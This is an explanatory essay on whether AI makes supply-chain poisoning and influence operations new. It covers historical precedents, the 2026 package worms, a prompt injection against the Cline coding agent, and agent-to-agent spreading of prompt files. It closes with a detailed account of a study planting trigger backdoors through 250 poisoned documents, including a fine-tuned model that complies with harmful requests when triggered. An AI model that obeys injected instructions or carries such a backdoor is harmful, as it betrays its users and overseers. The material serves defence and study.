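# AI-driven influence operations and supply-chain poisoning: what is new and what is not

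## The question, the terms and the older cases

Supply-chain attacks and influence operations both reach their victims through something the victims already trust. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a component or a supplier, and customers then install the compromised product. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does. European Union officials call such an effort foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) when foreign actors are behind it. The term describes manipulative conduct, so it can cover true material pushed by fake accounts as well as lies. Intelligence services used both kinds of attack long before ChatGPT.

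AI has brought influence operations and supply-chain poisoning together. Developers assemble AI systems from text, software and ready-made models that strangers publish. Some of that text is propaganda, which governments can use AI to write. Data poisoning means placing material where an AI system will learn from it or look it up, in order to change the system's output. Researchers were already trying it on spam filters in the 2000s. Whether this danger is new affects how to defend against it. If these are familiar software and propaganda problems in a new place, most of the defences exist and somebody has to apply them, but if the danger is new, the old defences will leave gaps.

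### Two positions

The case for continuity starts with how companies make AI products. A firm that buys one depends on datasets, code libraries and models from suppliers it has never met, and it cannot see most of them, as was already true of software. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou concludes that governments should improve their existing supply-chain tools instead of inventing new ones. One such tool is the software bill of materials, an inventory of every component in a program, which lets a buyer find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The same reasoning extends to propaganda, because propagandists were planting stories for others to repeat, and gaming search engines, before language models could do either for them. A chatbot that repeats a planted story is doing what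 careless editors did before it. On this view, anyone who calls an attack new has to name a step in it that has no older counterpart.

The argument that these attacks are new rests on what an attacker can now corrupt and who ends up deceived. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. Nobody can find the harmful ones by reading them line by line, and there may be no single bad piece to delete. Propagandists used to need people to read their material, but now a poisoned AI system can mislead an official who sees only a summary shaped by the falsehood, never the falsehood itself, as Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. An AI agent, a system that runs code or sends messages with little step-by-step direction, may also act on the falsehood before any person has looked at it.

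The positions are closer than they sound. Beykou, for RUSI, accepts that AI stretches the existing tools to their limits, because many dependencies are invisible to the buyer and keep changing after the purchase. The remaining disputes are about scale, autonomy and placement: whether AI makes an attack so cheap or so large that its effects change, whether agents carry out steps that used to need a person, and whether it matters that organisations now use AI to summarise, rank or recommend for the people who make their decisions.

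### How a language model takes in outside material

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build and use it in stages, and outside material can enter at each stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers text and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. The model guesses the next token, and the training program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar guesses. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain a great deal of information about grammar and facts, along with some errors. Much of the text comes from public sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Anyone who can publish a web page or edit an encyclopedia article can therefore try to get text into a future model's training data, though developers filter what they collect and may exclude it.

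Fine-tuning is a smaller and more targeted round of training. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that human raters or another program prefer. Outside material enters through datasets that the developer buys or downloads, and through the raters' judgments. Many developers also start from someone else's finished model. Hugging Face, a public library, held over 2.5 million models in February 2026, according to RUSI. A downloaded model comes with whatever its maker trained into it. That may include a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger.

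Retrieval happens after training, when somebody asks a question. Software searches the web or a company's files and copies the relevant passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The model's weights do not change. A false page posted in the morning can affect an answer the same afternoon, and its influence ends once the search stops finding it. Poisoned training data can't affect answers until the next model comes out, which may take months, but its effect can then last until the developer retrains or retires that model.

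Agents can also act on their own, for example by reading email, opening web pages, running other programs and installing software. The text an agent reads reaches the model through the same channel as its owner's instructions, and models do not reliably separate the two, so an attacker can put instructions on a web page that the agent follows. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Agents and models also run on ordinary code libraries, where conventional supply-chain attacks work unchanged.

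### Three software precedents

The idea that a component can be corrupt in a way no reader will notice is more than forty years old. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. His example was the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary instructions a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so the old version compiled each new one.

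Thompson first altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted both the user's password and one that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled that version once, installed the binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which in turn produced a corrupt login program from clean source. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who uses code from people they do not trust. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier system, Multics.

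The lecture weakens the argument that AI is different because nobody can inspect it, since people have long relied on components they cannot inspect in practice. There is still a difference, because each instruction in a binary has a defined meaning and an expert with enough time can work out what the binary does, whereas a single weight in a model has no such meaning on its own.

Thompson demonstrated that such an attack was possible. The standard real example dates from 2020, when Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in official updates to Orion, network-monitoring software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The case showed that a routine update from a legitimate supplier can carry an attack into thousands of organisations, including several government departments, that had followed standard security advice by keeping their software up to date.

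In the XZ Utils case, the attacker became the supplier. XZ Utils is a compression tool that ships with many versions of Linux, and a volunteer maintained it. *Lessons from XZ Utils*, which Cable and Black wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a multi-year effort to gain that maintainer's trust. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, became a co-maintainer, and in 2024 released two versions with a backdoor.

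The target was the server program through which administrators log in to remote machines over SSH, a standard secure connection. That program does not use XZ's code directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified it to work with another component that loads XZ. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list, that he came across the attack because logins on his test system were using too much processor time. A login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. When he traced the delay, he found that one part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release files, while most of it was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The hidden script also checked its environment and ran only in certain builds, which made the attack harder for investigators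 to reproduce.

By then, the bad versions had spread mostly to pre-release editions of Linux. Cable and Black credit the openness of the code for letting a developer spot the attack, and they also call the outcome fortunate. The half-second delay was easy to miss, but it could be measured. A model that gives slightly slanted answers may produce no comparable symptom.

### Three influence precedents

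On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, a small left-wing newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter from a "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". It claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS in biological weapons experiments. In *Operation INFEKTION*, an article in the CIA's journal, Boghardt (2009) finds little doubt that the KGB, the Soviet security service, wrote the letter. The KGB had helped set up the newspaper in 1967 for purposes like this one. It usually launched a story outside the Soviet press to hide Moscow's involvement, then let Soviet media quote the foreign source. Most of the letter was accurate. It listed facts about AIDS and American weapons research, and added one false conclusion.

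No other outlet picked up the letter for more than two years, and Boghardt calls it "a dud". In October 1985 a Soviet weekly revived the claim, citing the *Patriot* as its source. East German intelligence then promoted a pamphlet by Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist who believed the theory. Officers handed it out at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986. By late 1987 the story had appeared in the media of 80 countries, in 25 languages.

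Later archive work corrected parts of this account. In the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring published a telegram of 7 September 1985 in which the KGB asked Bulgarian colleagues for help and pointed them to reports in the Indian press. They also showed that the East German codename was "Denver", not "Infektion", which appears nowhere in the files on AIDS. The telegram is the earliest conclusive evidence of the campaign, so the link to the 1983 letter is very likely but still an inference. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Selvage adds that the KGB took the accusation from rumours already circulating in the United States, added the army laboratory at Fort Detrick as the location, and spread it abroad. American conspiracy theorists then began to cite the KGB's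 version.

The AIDS story showed that a state can spread a claim through sources its audience does not connect with the state, and that the claim can persist after a confession. Russia's foreign intelligence chief admitted the KGB's role in 1992, but the French service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik was still citing Segal in 2018, according to the Wilson Center historians.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with Kremlin backing, did not need editors to reach the public, as the KGB had. In the run-up to the 2016 US election, its staff posed as Americans on social media. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets in the social media volume of the official account, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in 2019. Advertisements dominated early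 press coverage but were a small part of the operation. They cost about $100,000 over two years, while the agency's running costs were about $1.25 million a month. Staff also persuaded unwitting Americans to sign petitions and help organise rallies.

The analysis firm New Knowledge, using data that the platforms gave the committee, estimated that the agency reached 126 million people on Facebook alone. That figure measures exposure, not how many people changed their minds. The monthly budget is more useful here because it shows roughly what a large operation cost when people had to write every post. It gives a baseline for judging claims that AI has made such work cheap.

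Manipulators who exploit data voids target a search engine first and reach people through its results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for search queries that return few or no good results because little reliable material exists. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that almost nobody had searched for until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, the far-left protest movement, knowing that search engines had almost nothing else to show. *Newsweek* then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution, so readers saw only the accusation.

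Search ranking decides what most people see. On Bing, fewer than 3 percent of queries led to a second page of results. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages cannot solve the problem, since new ones will fill the same gap, and that somebody has to supply good material instead. A later edition, *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), classed the voids as a security vulnerability, which moved the subject from propaganda towards software. Exploiting data voids is the closest older precedent for feeding propaganda to chatbots. A manipulator fools a ranking program, which then delivers the result to someone who asked in good faith.

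### Degree, kind and five questions

A step in an attack is new in degree when AI makes an old step cheaper, faster or larger. It is new in kind when it has no close precedent, or when defenders cannot adapt existing defences to it. The condition about defences is needed because a step can closely resemble an old one and still defeat every tool built for the old one.

The older cases show the difference between a change in degree and a change in kind. The Internet Research Agency used a false local voice, as the *Patriot* letter had, and drew in sincere helpers, as East German intelligence had with Segal. The volume and speed grew, so most of the change was in degree. It still matters, because a government can answer one letter by itself but needs the platforms' help to deal with ten million tweets. Thompson's compiler is closer to a change in kind, at least for anyone whose only defence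 was to read source code.

Whole incidents are hard to compare, since a poisoned model and a planted newspaper letter have little in common on the surface. Five questions break them into parts that do compare:

1. How does the attacker get in?
2. Who or what does the attacker deceive?
3. How do defenders find the attack?
4. How do they undo it?
5. Who acts on the result?

Each of these questions has a clear answer in the SolarWinds case. Most of the detail here comes from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

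The attackers got in through SolarWinds' own network. The company's chief executive dated the breach to around January 2019, but GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), an earlier summary, had put it in September 2019. Officers of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service first inserted harmless code into the Orion software as a test. In February 2020 they inserted the backdoor, and customers could download the corrupted updates from late March until early June.

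The attackers deceived SolarWinds, which released the updates without realising they contained malicious code, and then the customers who trusted SolarWinds. They misled people only about whether the software was safe to install, not about subjects such as politics or medicine. Once installed, the malicious file lay dormant for about two weeks to avoid detection.

The security firm FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first bad update, and traced the problem back to Orion. No inspection of the updates had caught the problem. According to GAO, six of the 23 civilian agencies that reported on the incident told CISA that they could not produce enough log data to work out what had happened on their networks.

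Undoing the attack was laborious, but the steps were clear. Investigators could list the affected versions of Orion. On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off the machines running them, and then to rebuild systems and reset accounts or move to safe versions. Several agencies still had steps to complete the following June, and GAO warned that the intruders might have left other ways in that nobody had found. Even so, defenders could tell a bad copy from a good one and replace it. It is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for a model that has learned from poisoned text.

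Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received a corrupted update, but the company estimated that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100, including nine federal agencies. The backdoor sent back information about the networks it had reached, and the Russian operators used it to choose which ones to spy on. After the backdoor was installed, the operators carried out every important step themselves, and the claim that AI makes such attacks autonomous is about this stage.

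## Poisoned software packages: LiteLLM and worms that run through AI agents

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to AI providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They used the credentials from each theft to carry out the next, and a program did part of the spreading. The Russian operators behind the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, chose their victims by hand. The LiteLLM attackers could have done all of this without AI, though the case looks like an AI attack because LiteLLM connects to AI providers.

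Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. The Python Package Index (PyPI) serves Python, the usual language for AI software, and npm serves JavaScript. Packages often depend on other packages, so a single install command can download dozens that the programmer has never heard of. To publish a new version, a project's computer typically uses a token, a string of characters that takes the place of a password. Anyone who copies the token can publish in the project's name.

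### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release, so it runs where they keep their publishing credentials. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when a group calling itself TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service so that they pointed to malicious code. Projects that requested one of those versions then received the attackers' code, even if they had been using the same label for months.

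The corrupted scanner collected credentials from the build systems it ran on, and within a day TeamPCP had moved on to npm. Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, counted 47 packages carrying a new worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. His employer, the security firm Aikido, detected the worm on the evening of 20 March. The worm used each npm token it stole to find the packages that token could publish, then republished them with a copy of itself inside. It kept each package's original description so that the package would look unchanged.

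Two days later the group was distributing a script that erased machines whose time zone and language settings pointed to Iran. On 23 March the group reached Checkmarx, another security company.

TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, using a publishing token that had leaked through Trivy, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. The added code gathered passwords and keys for cloud services, databases, cryptocurrency wallets and build systems, and sent them to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's own. The code ran when a program used the gateway in one version, and whenever Python started on the machine in the other.

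A mistake in that second version made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer ran out of capacity. A developer whose computer was affected looked for the cause. He hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM; it came with an add-on for his AI code editor. A performance problem also exposed the XZ Utils backdoor.

### Two and a half hours

PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the project about 1 hour 12 minutes later, so nobody could install it. PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, during which people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

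From these figures PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week. The middle of that range is about 1,700 a minute, or roughly 258,000 over 152 minutes. If 119,000 of those installations received a malicious version, the share is 46 percent. The low end of the weekly range gives 53 percent, and the high end gives 39 percent.

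The estimate is rough because it assumes that traffic during the attack matched the weekly average. The 119,000 figure is also not a count of victims, since a build system may download the same package many times a day, and one of the two versions did nothing on a machine that never ran the gateway. Still, nearly half of installations would accept any new version published under LiteLLM's name. Most of the others specified an exact earlier version, a practice called pinning, and got clean code.

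### What AI had to do with it

Stealing tokens and republishing other people's packages are old techniques. TeamPCP used them on both AI and non-AI software, including Telnyx, a library for phone services, on 27 March. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx, longer than for LiteLLM, even though reports from trusted users triggered the quarantine automatically. In both cases the attackers deceived software suppliers and their customers about whether a package was safe to run, as the SolarWinds attackers had.

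LiteLLM's role as an AI gateway made it a more valuable target. A gateway needs a company's account keys for every AI provider it connects to, and a thief who copies them can run models at the company's expense. It also handles the text of each request, which may contain confidential material. But the malware took whatever credentials it could find, and Datadog lists nothing that it sought only from AI services. It did collect environment variables, where companies often keep AI keys, but so do most thefts of this type. LiteLLM was installed up to 20 million times a week, so it would have been an attractive target even if it had nothing to do with AI.

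Deleting the package does not finish the cleanup, because stolen credentials keep working until their owner replaces them. Datadog therefore advised organisations to treat every credential reachable from a machine that had installed a bad version as stolen, and to review any software they had recently published from those machines. The review matters because each victim might also supply software to others, unlike most SolarWinds customers.

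### Pinned versions, waiting periods and short-lived tokens

The defences PyPI recommends aren't specific to AI either. One is a lock file, which records the exact version of every package along with a checksum, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If someone swaps the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation fails. For build add-ons, PyPI advises identifying code by its fingerprint instead of its version label, because someone can point a label at different code. A project that had done this with Trivy would have kept running the code it already had.

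Another defense is a waiting period, or cooldown, which makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases. The security firm JFrog says that customers who used its version of this rule were not exposed to a later wave of npm attacks, because every malicious package was flagged within 24 hours. JFrog sells the product, but the PyPI timings support the general claim.

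Waiting to install a new version can delay an urgent security fix. PyPI therefore suggests pairing the delay with a scanner that identifies such fixes, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already exempt them from the delay. A more serious problem is that PyPI learned of the LiteLLM malware from 13 user reports, and if every user waited three days, malware might go unnoticed for three days. Avoiding that depends on security firms scanning new releases before anyone runs them. Aikido's detection of CanisterWorm suggests that they can catch malware this way, at least when the code resembles earlier attacks.

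The remaining defence, trusted publishing, replaces long-lived credentials with tokens that soon expire. The registry recognises a project's build system and gives it a token, so a thief has little time to use a stolen copy. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after the attacks. But a flaw in npm's version left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). An attacker who takes over the build system itself can also use it to publish, so PyPI recommends that a person approve each release as well.

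### Worms that needed no AI

CanisterWorm followed a pattern that was six months old. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud had spread through npm by stealing publishing credentials and using them to infect more packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, treats it as the point where npm attacks went from a nuisance to a serious threat. Xygeni's *Npm Worms, AI Attacks, and the New Supply Chain Threats* describes a worm that harvested secrets but didn't try to steal money or destroy systems, so the damage could come later, from whoever used the secrets. Xygeni also credits the worm with pushing GitHub, which owns npm, to retire its weaker publishing tokens and promote trusted publishing.

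Retiring them did not stop the attacks. On 11 May 2026, a campaign poisoned 170 legitimate packages on npm and PyPI within five hours, including one from the French AI company Mistral, according to Datadog's *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026). Another npm worm, ChainDrop, followed in August, but its size remains uncertain. The security firm SafeDep verified 353 poisoned versions of 79 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026). Aikido reported 1,381 versions of 868 packages, but there was no complete public list to check that figure against.

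By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described the whole cycle as ordinary. A developer installs a poisoned package, which steals the developer's publishing credentials and uses them to poison more packages, with no further action needed from the attacker after the first break-in.

These worms followed fixed instructions to carry out the steps that SolarWinds' attackers had performed themselves, which weakens the claim that AI is what makes attacks autonomous. Self-copying programs go back at least to the Morris worm of 1988. Package registries added a way to distribute copies that look like routine updates from a known supplier. An AI model might help a worm adapt to a victim its author had not anticipated, but the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 spread quickly without that help.

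### MemOS: malware in an agent's memory

The next two cases involve AI more closely, because the malware runs through the agent software itself. MemOS, made by the company MemTensor, gives agents a memory. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so MemOS stores notes and supplies the relevant ones when a new request comes in. On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two MemTensor packages, one on npm and one on PyPI. This took about three and a half hours, according to the timeline in a Taiwanese news report, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, an alert from the security firm Socket, described the aim as stealing developers' secrets.

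The attackers got in by a familiar method. SafeDep found that they had added code to MemTensor's release process that captured its publishing tokens. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, a Russian account of SafeDep's and Aikido's findings, that nobody has confirmed how they got permission to change that process.

The timing of the MemOS malware was less familiar. Much package malware runs during installation, and careful developers use a setting that prevents this. The npm version of the MemOS malware ran when the agent started, and again each time the agent looked something up in its memory. At each lookup it also received the text of the user's request, as the security firm StepSecurity explained in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). Blocking installation scripts therefore did not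 stop it, as Antipov points out.

StepSecurity's explanation of why attackers value this position would apply to any agent add-on. The add-on runs inside a program that handles whatever the user types and may inherit the user's credentials. 林 adds that developers have given little thought to how the components of AI projects might be attacked. An attacker in that position could presumably also alter what the agent remembers, but the security firms described only theft.

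The MemOS worm could publish infected packages on both registries, but Aikido found no public project that it had spread to. By 28 September, the two original packages were still the only confirmed cases, and both registries had clean versions again. The attack was new in where the code sat and what information it could capture. The theft itself was familiar, and users would have been protected by either of two existing defences, waiting before installing new releases or pinning versions.

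### testmetest: opening a project is enough

The "testmetest" campaign, named after a suffix on many of its npm packages, could attack developers without them installing anything. JFrog's analysis of 26 October 2026, which dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) summarises, found malicious settings files in 42 GitHub projects belonging to 11 legitimate owners. When someone opened one of these projects in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, or in the ordinary code editor VS Code, the settings could make the tool run the attackers' program. The program then stole GitHub and npm tokens and used them to infect more projects and packages.

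SafeDep had noticed the campaign a few days earlier, when it looked like a trial run with no real victims. JFrog traced hijacked accounts back to July and a scripted wave of infections to late September. The attackers had copied dates from each project's real history, so their changes looked older than they were. The number of developers who ran the malware is unknown, partly because JFrog could not decrypt 27 files of the attackers' data.

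The trick did not depend on AI tools, though they were convenient here. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examined an earlier worm, Miasma, that had used the same kind of trick in the settings of seven tools: three AI coding tools, VS Code, and three package managers (programs that install packages). Unit 42 found that ChainDrop had also used AI coding tools to stay on infected machines.

The closest precedent dates back even further, to the 1990s, when viruses spread through Word documents containing macros, small programs that could run when someone opened the file. People thought of a document as something to read, much as programmers think of a downloaded project as something to look at. Microsoft now blocks macros by default in files from the internet, and coding tools can similarly require the user's agreement before running a new project's settings. dasTECHNO notes that whether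 a tool asks first depends on the tool and how its user has set it up.

### When an agent does the installing

A programmer who installs packages by hand may spot a misspelled name or wonder why a small library has a new owner. An agent can install packages many times a day unwatched, often under its user's account and with access to that user's credentials. That removes a human check, although the check already seems to have been weak, since nearly half of the LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically.

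Permission prompts lose some of their value in the same way. People click through them out of habit, and the owner of an unattended agent may have answered them all in advance, for projects the agent has not yet opened.

So far the difference is one of degree, but prompt injection is a more serious change. In the MemOS and testmetest attacks, the malicious code ran in the software around the language model, without fooling the model itself. An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, depended on fooling a model. On 28 January 2026 someone filed what looked like a performance report with the Cline project, and its title contained an instruction to install a package from a particular address. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get the malicious package into an official Cline update.

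The security blog Grith, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), called this the supply-chain version of a "confused deputy". The term dates from the 1980s and describes a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and the corrupted update passed that authority to a second agent they had never evaluated. The older concept covers the misuse of authority better than it covers the persuasion, because a conventional program would have treated the title of a report as text to store and display. Giving an agent fewer permissions limits the damage it can do but does not stop attackers from persuading it.

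Researchers have gone further and made the text itself spread. Many agents keep a file of standing instructions that they reread at the start of each session. Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that a passage in such a file can get an agent to pass it on to other agents, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). No package worm works like this. The passage is probably most like a chain letter, which spreads by asking its readers to copy it. In the experiment, a one-paragraph warning to the agents cut the spread to almost nothing, but a real attacker could rewrite the passage until some agents disregarded the warning.

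Agents do make one defence, the three-day wait, easier to enforce. A company has to persuade its programmers to observe the wait or change the settings on each of their machines, but it can impose the rule on all of its agents at once. Agents also won't skip the wait out of impatience.

### Disguising malware with AI

Amazon has linked North Korean hackers to attacks on open-source packages and warned that generative AI is helping them disguise their malware, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). Disguising malware is an old technique, but doing it better could weaken defences that rely on scanners recognising malicious code soon after release.

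## The 250-document experiment: planting a backdoor through training data

In the package attacks of 2026, the malicious code sat in files that somebody could find and delete. Poisoned training data leaves no such file in the finished model, only small adjustments to the weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in both their smallest model and their largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much text. This contradicted researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, which had seemed to give large models some protection because they train on hundreds of billions of tokens.

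### Spam filters, street signs and web pages

In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learned from its users' mail which words were signs of spam. They used junk messages full of ordinary words. Once users marked these messages as spam, the filter treated the ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Poisoning 1 percent of the training messages made the filter useless, though users would soon notice the missing mail.

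In the BadNets experiments, published in 2017, Gu and colleagues at New York University trained an image classifier to make errors when it saw a trigger. The classifier read American street signs accurately, but when a stop sign carried a small sticker, it reported a speed limit. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this backdoor. It survived in weaker form when the researchers retrained the classifier on Swedish signs, so such a backdoor could threaten anyone who builds on a downloaded model.

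Both experiments assumed that the attacker had access to the training data. Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* how an outsider could get it. Developers were distributing large image collections as lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 percent of a popular collection. Wikipedia offered another route. Its public snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before a snapshot and leave volunteers no time to undo the change. Souly and colleagues cite an upper estimate that 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens could be poisoned this way, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training dataset.

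Getting that much text into a dataset would require editing a large part of Wikipedia, and somebody would probably notice. An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents can be far more discreet.

### Seventy-two training runs

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents, scattered at random through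 the training data, and trained each version three times, for 72 runs in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose this modest goal because they could measure gibberish during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after fine-tuning.

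They measured success by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. If a model gave every token in a passage a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the passage has a perplexity of 10. For a passage of N tokens, the formula is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

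The attack failed in models of every size with 100 poisoned documents and worked in all of them with 250. The final increase in perplexity was about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 or more in the others. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb about a quarter of the way through training, when the models had seen around 125 of them. The larger models needed slightly fewer documents than the smallest.

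The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Earlier researchers had planted similar backdoors by controlling 0.1 percent of the training data. Poisoning the largest model at that rate would have taken about 155,000 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
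|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues argue that an attacker's job gets easier as models grow, contrary to the older assumption, because a bigger dataset offers more places to insert the same number of documents. They add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data. Another likely reason the dilution didn't prevent the attack is that the trigger appeared nowhere in the clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicted what the model learned about it from the poisoned documents.

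A cheaper experiment supported the result with a different behaviour. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in. The model learned to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success much better than the share did.

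### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and an attacker needs a different kind of access, perhaps as one of the contractors who write the examples. The team started with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and tried to make it comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The training data combined harmless questions and answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack required.

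The team fitted these runs with an equation that gives the success rate as 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To hold the success rate steady as n grows, the attacker must keep 0.86^β × ln n constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln n by about 1.67, and three or four extra poisoned examples make up for that. The team cautions that other equations could fit the same data, so this estimate is rough.

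The backdoored Llama was also hard to tell from a safe one. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 refused every harmful request that came without the trigger, and 93 percent of those with a similar but wrong phrase. With the real trigger, it complied 96 percent of the time.

The researchers repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced German answers to more than 80 percent of triggered prompts, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended on the training settings. With the smallest dataset, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples when each one changed the model's weights a lot, and 90 when each changed them less. In these experiments, the number needed barely grew with the size of the dataset, and 250 was the figure for one attack under one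 set of conditions.

### Gibberish, medical falsehoods and politics

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Other researchers had already found that such behaviour was harder to plant than gibberish. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. The team did not follow any attack from a poisoned web page through to a finished commercial product. Ordinary quality filters also remove the kind of document that ends in hundreds of random tokens, so a real attacker would need to write something less conspicuous.

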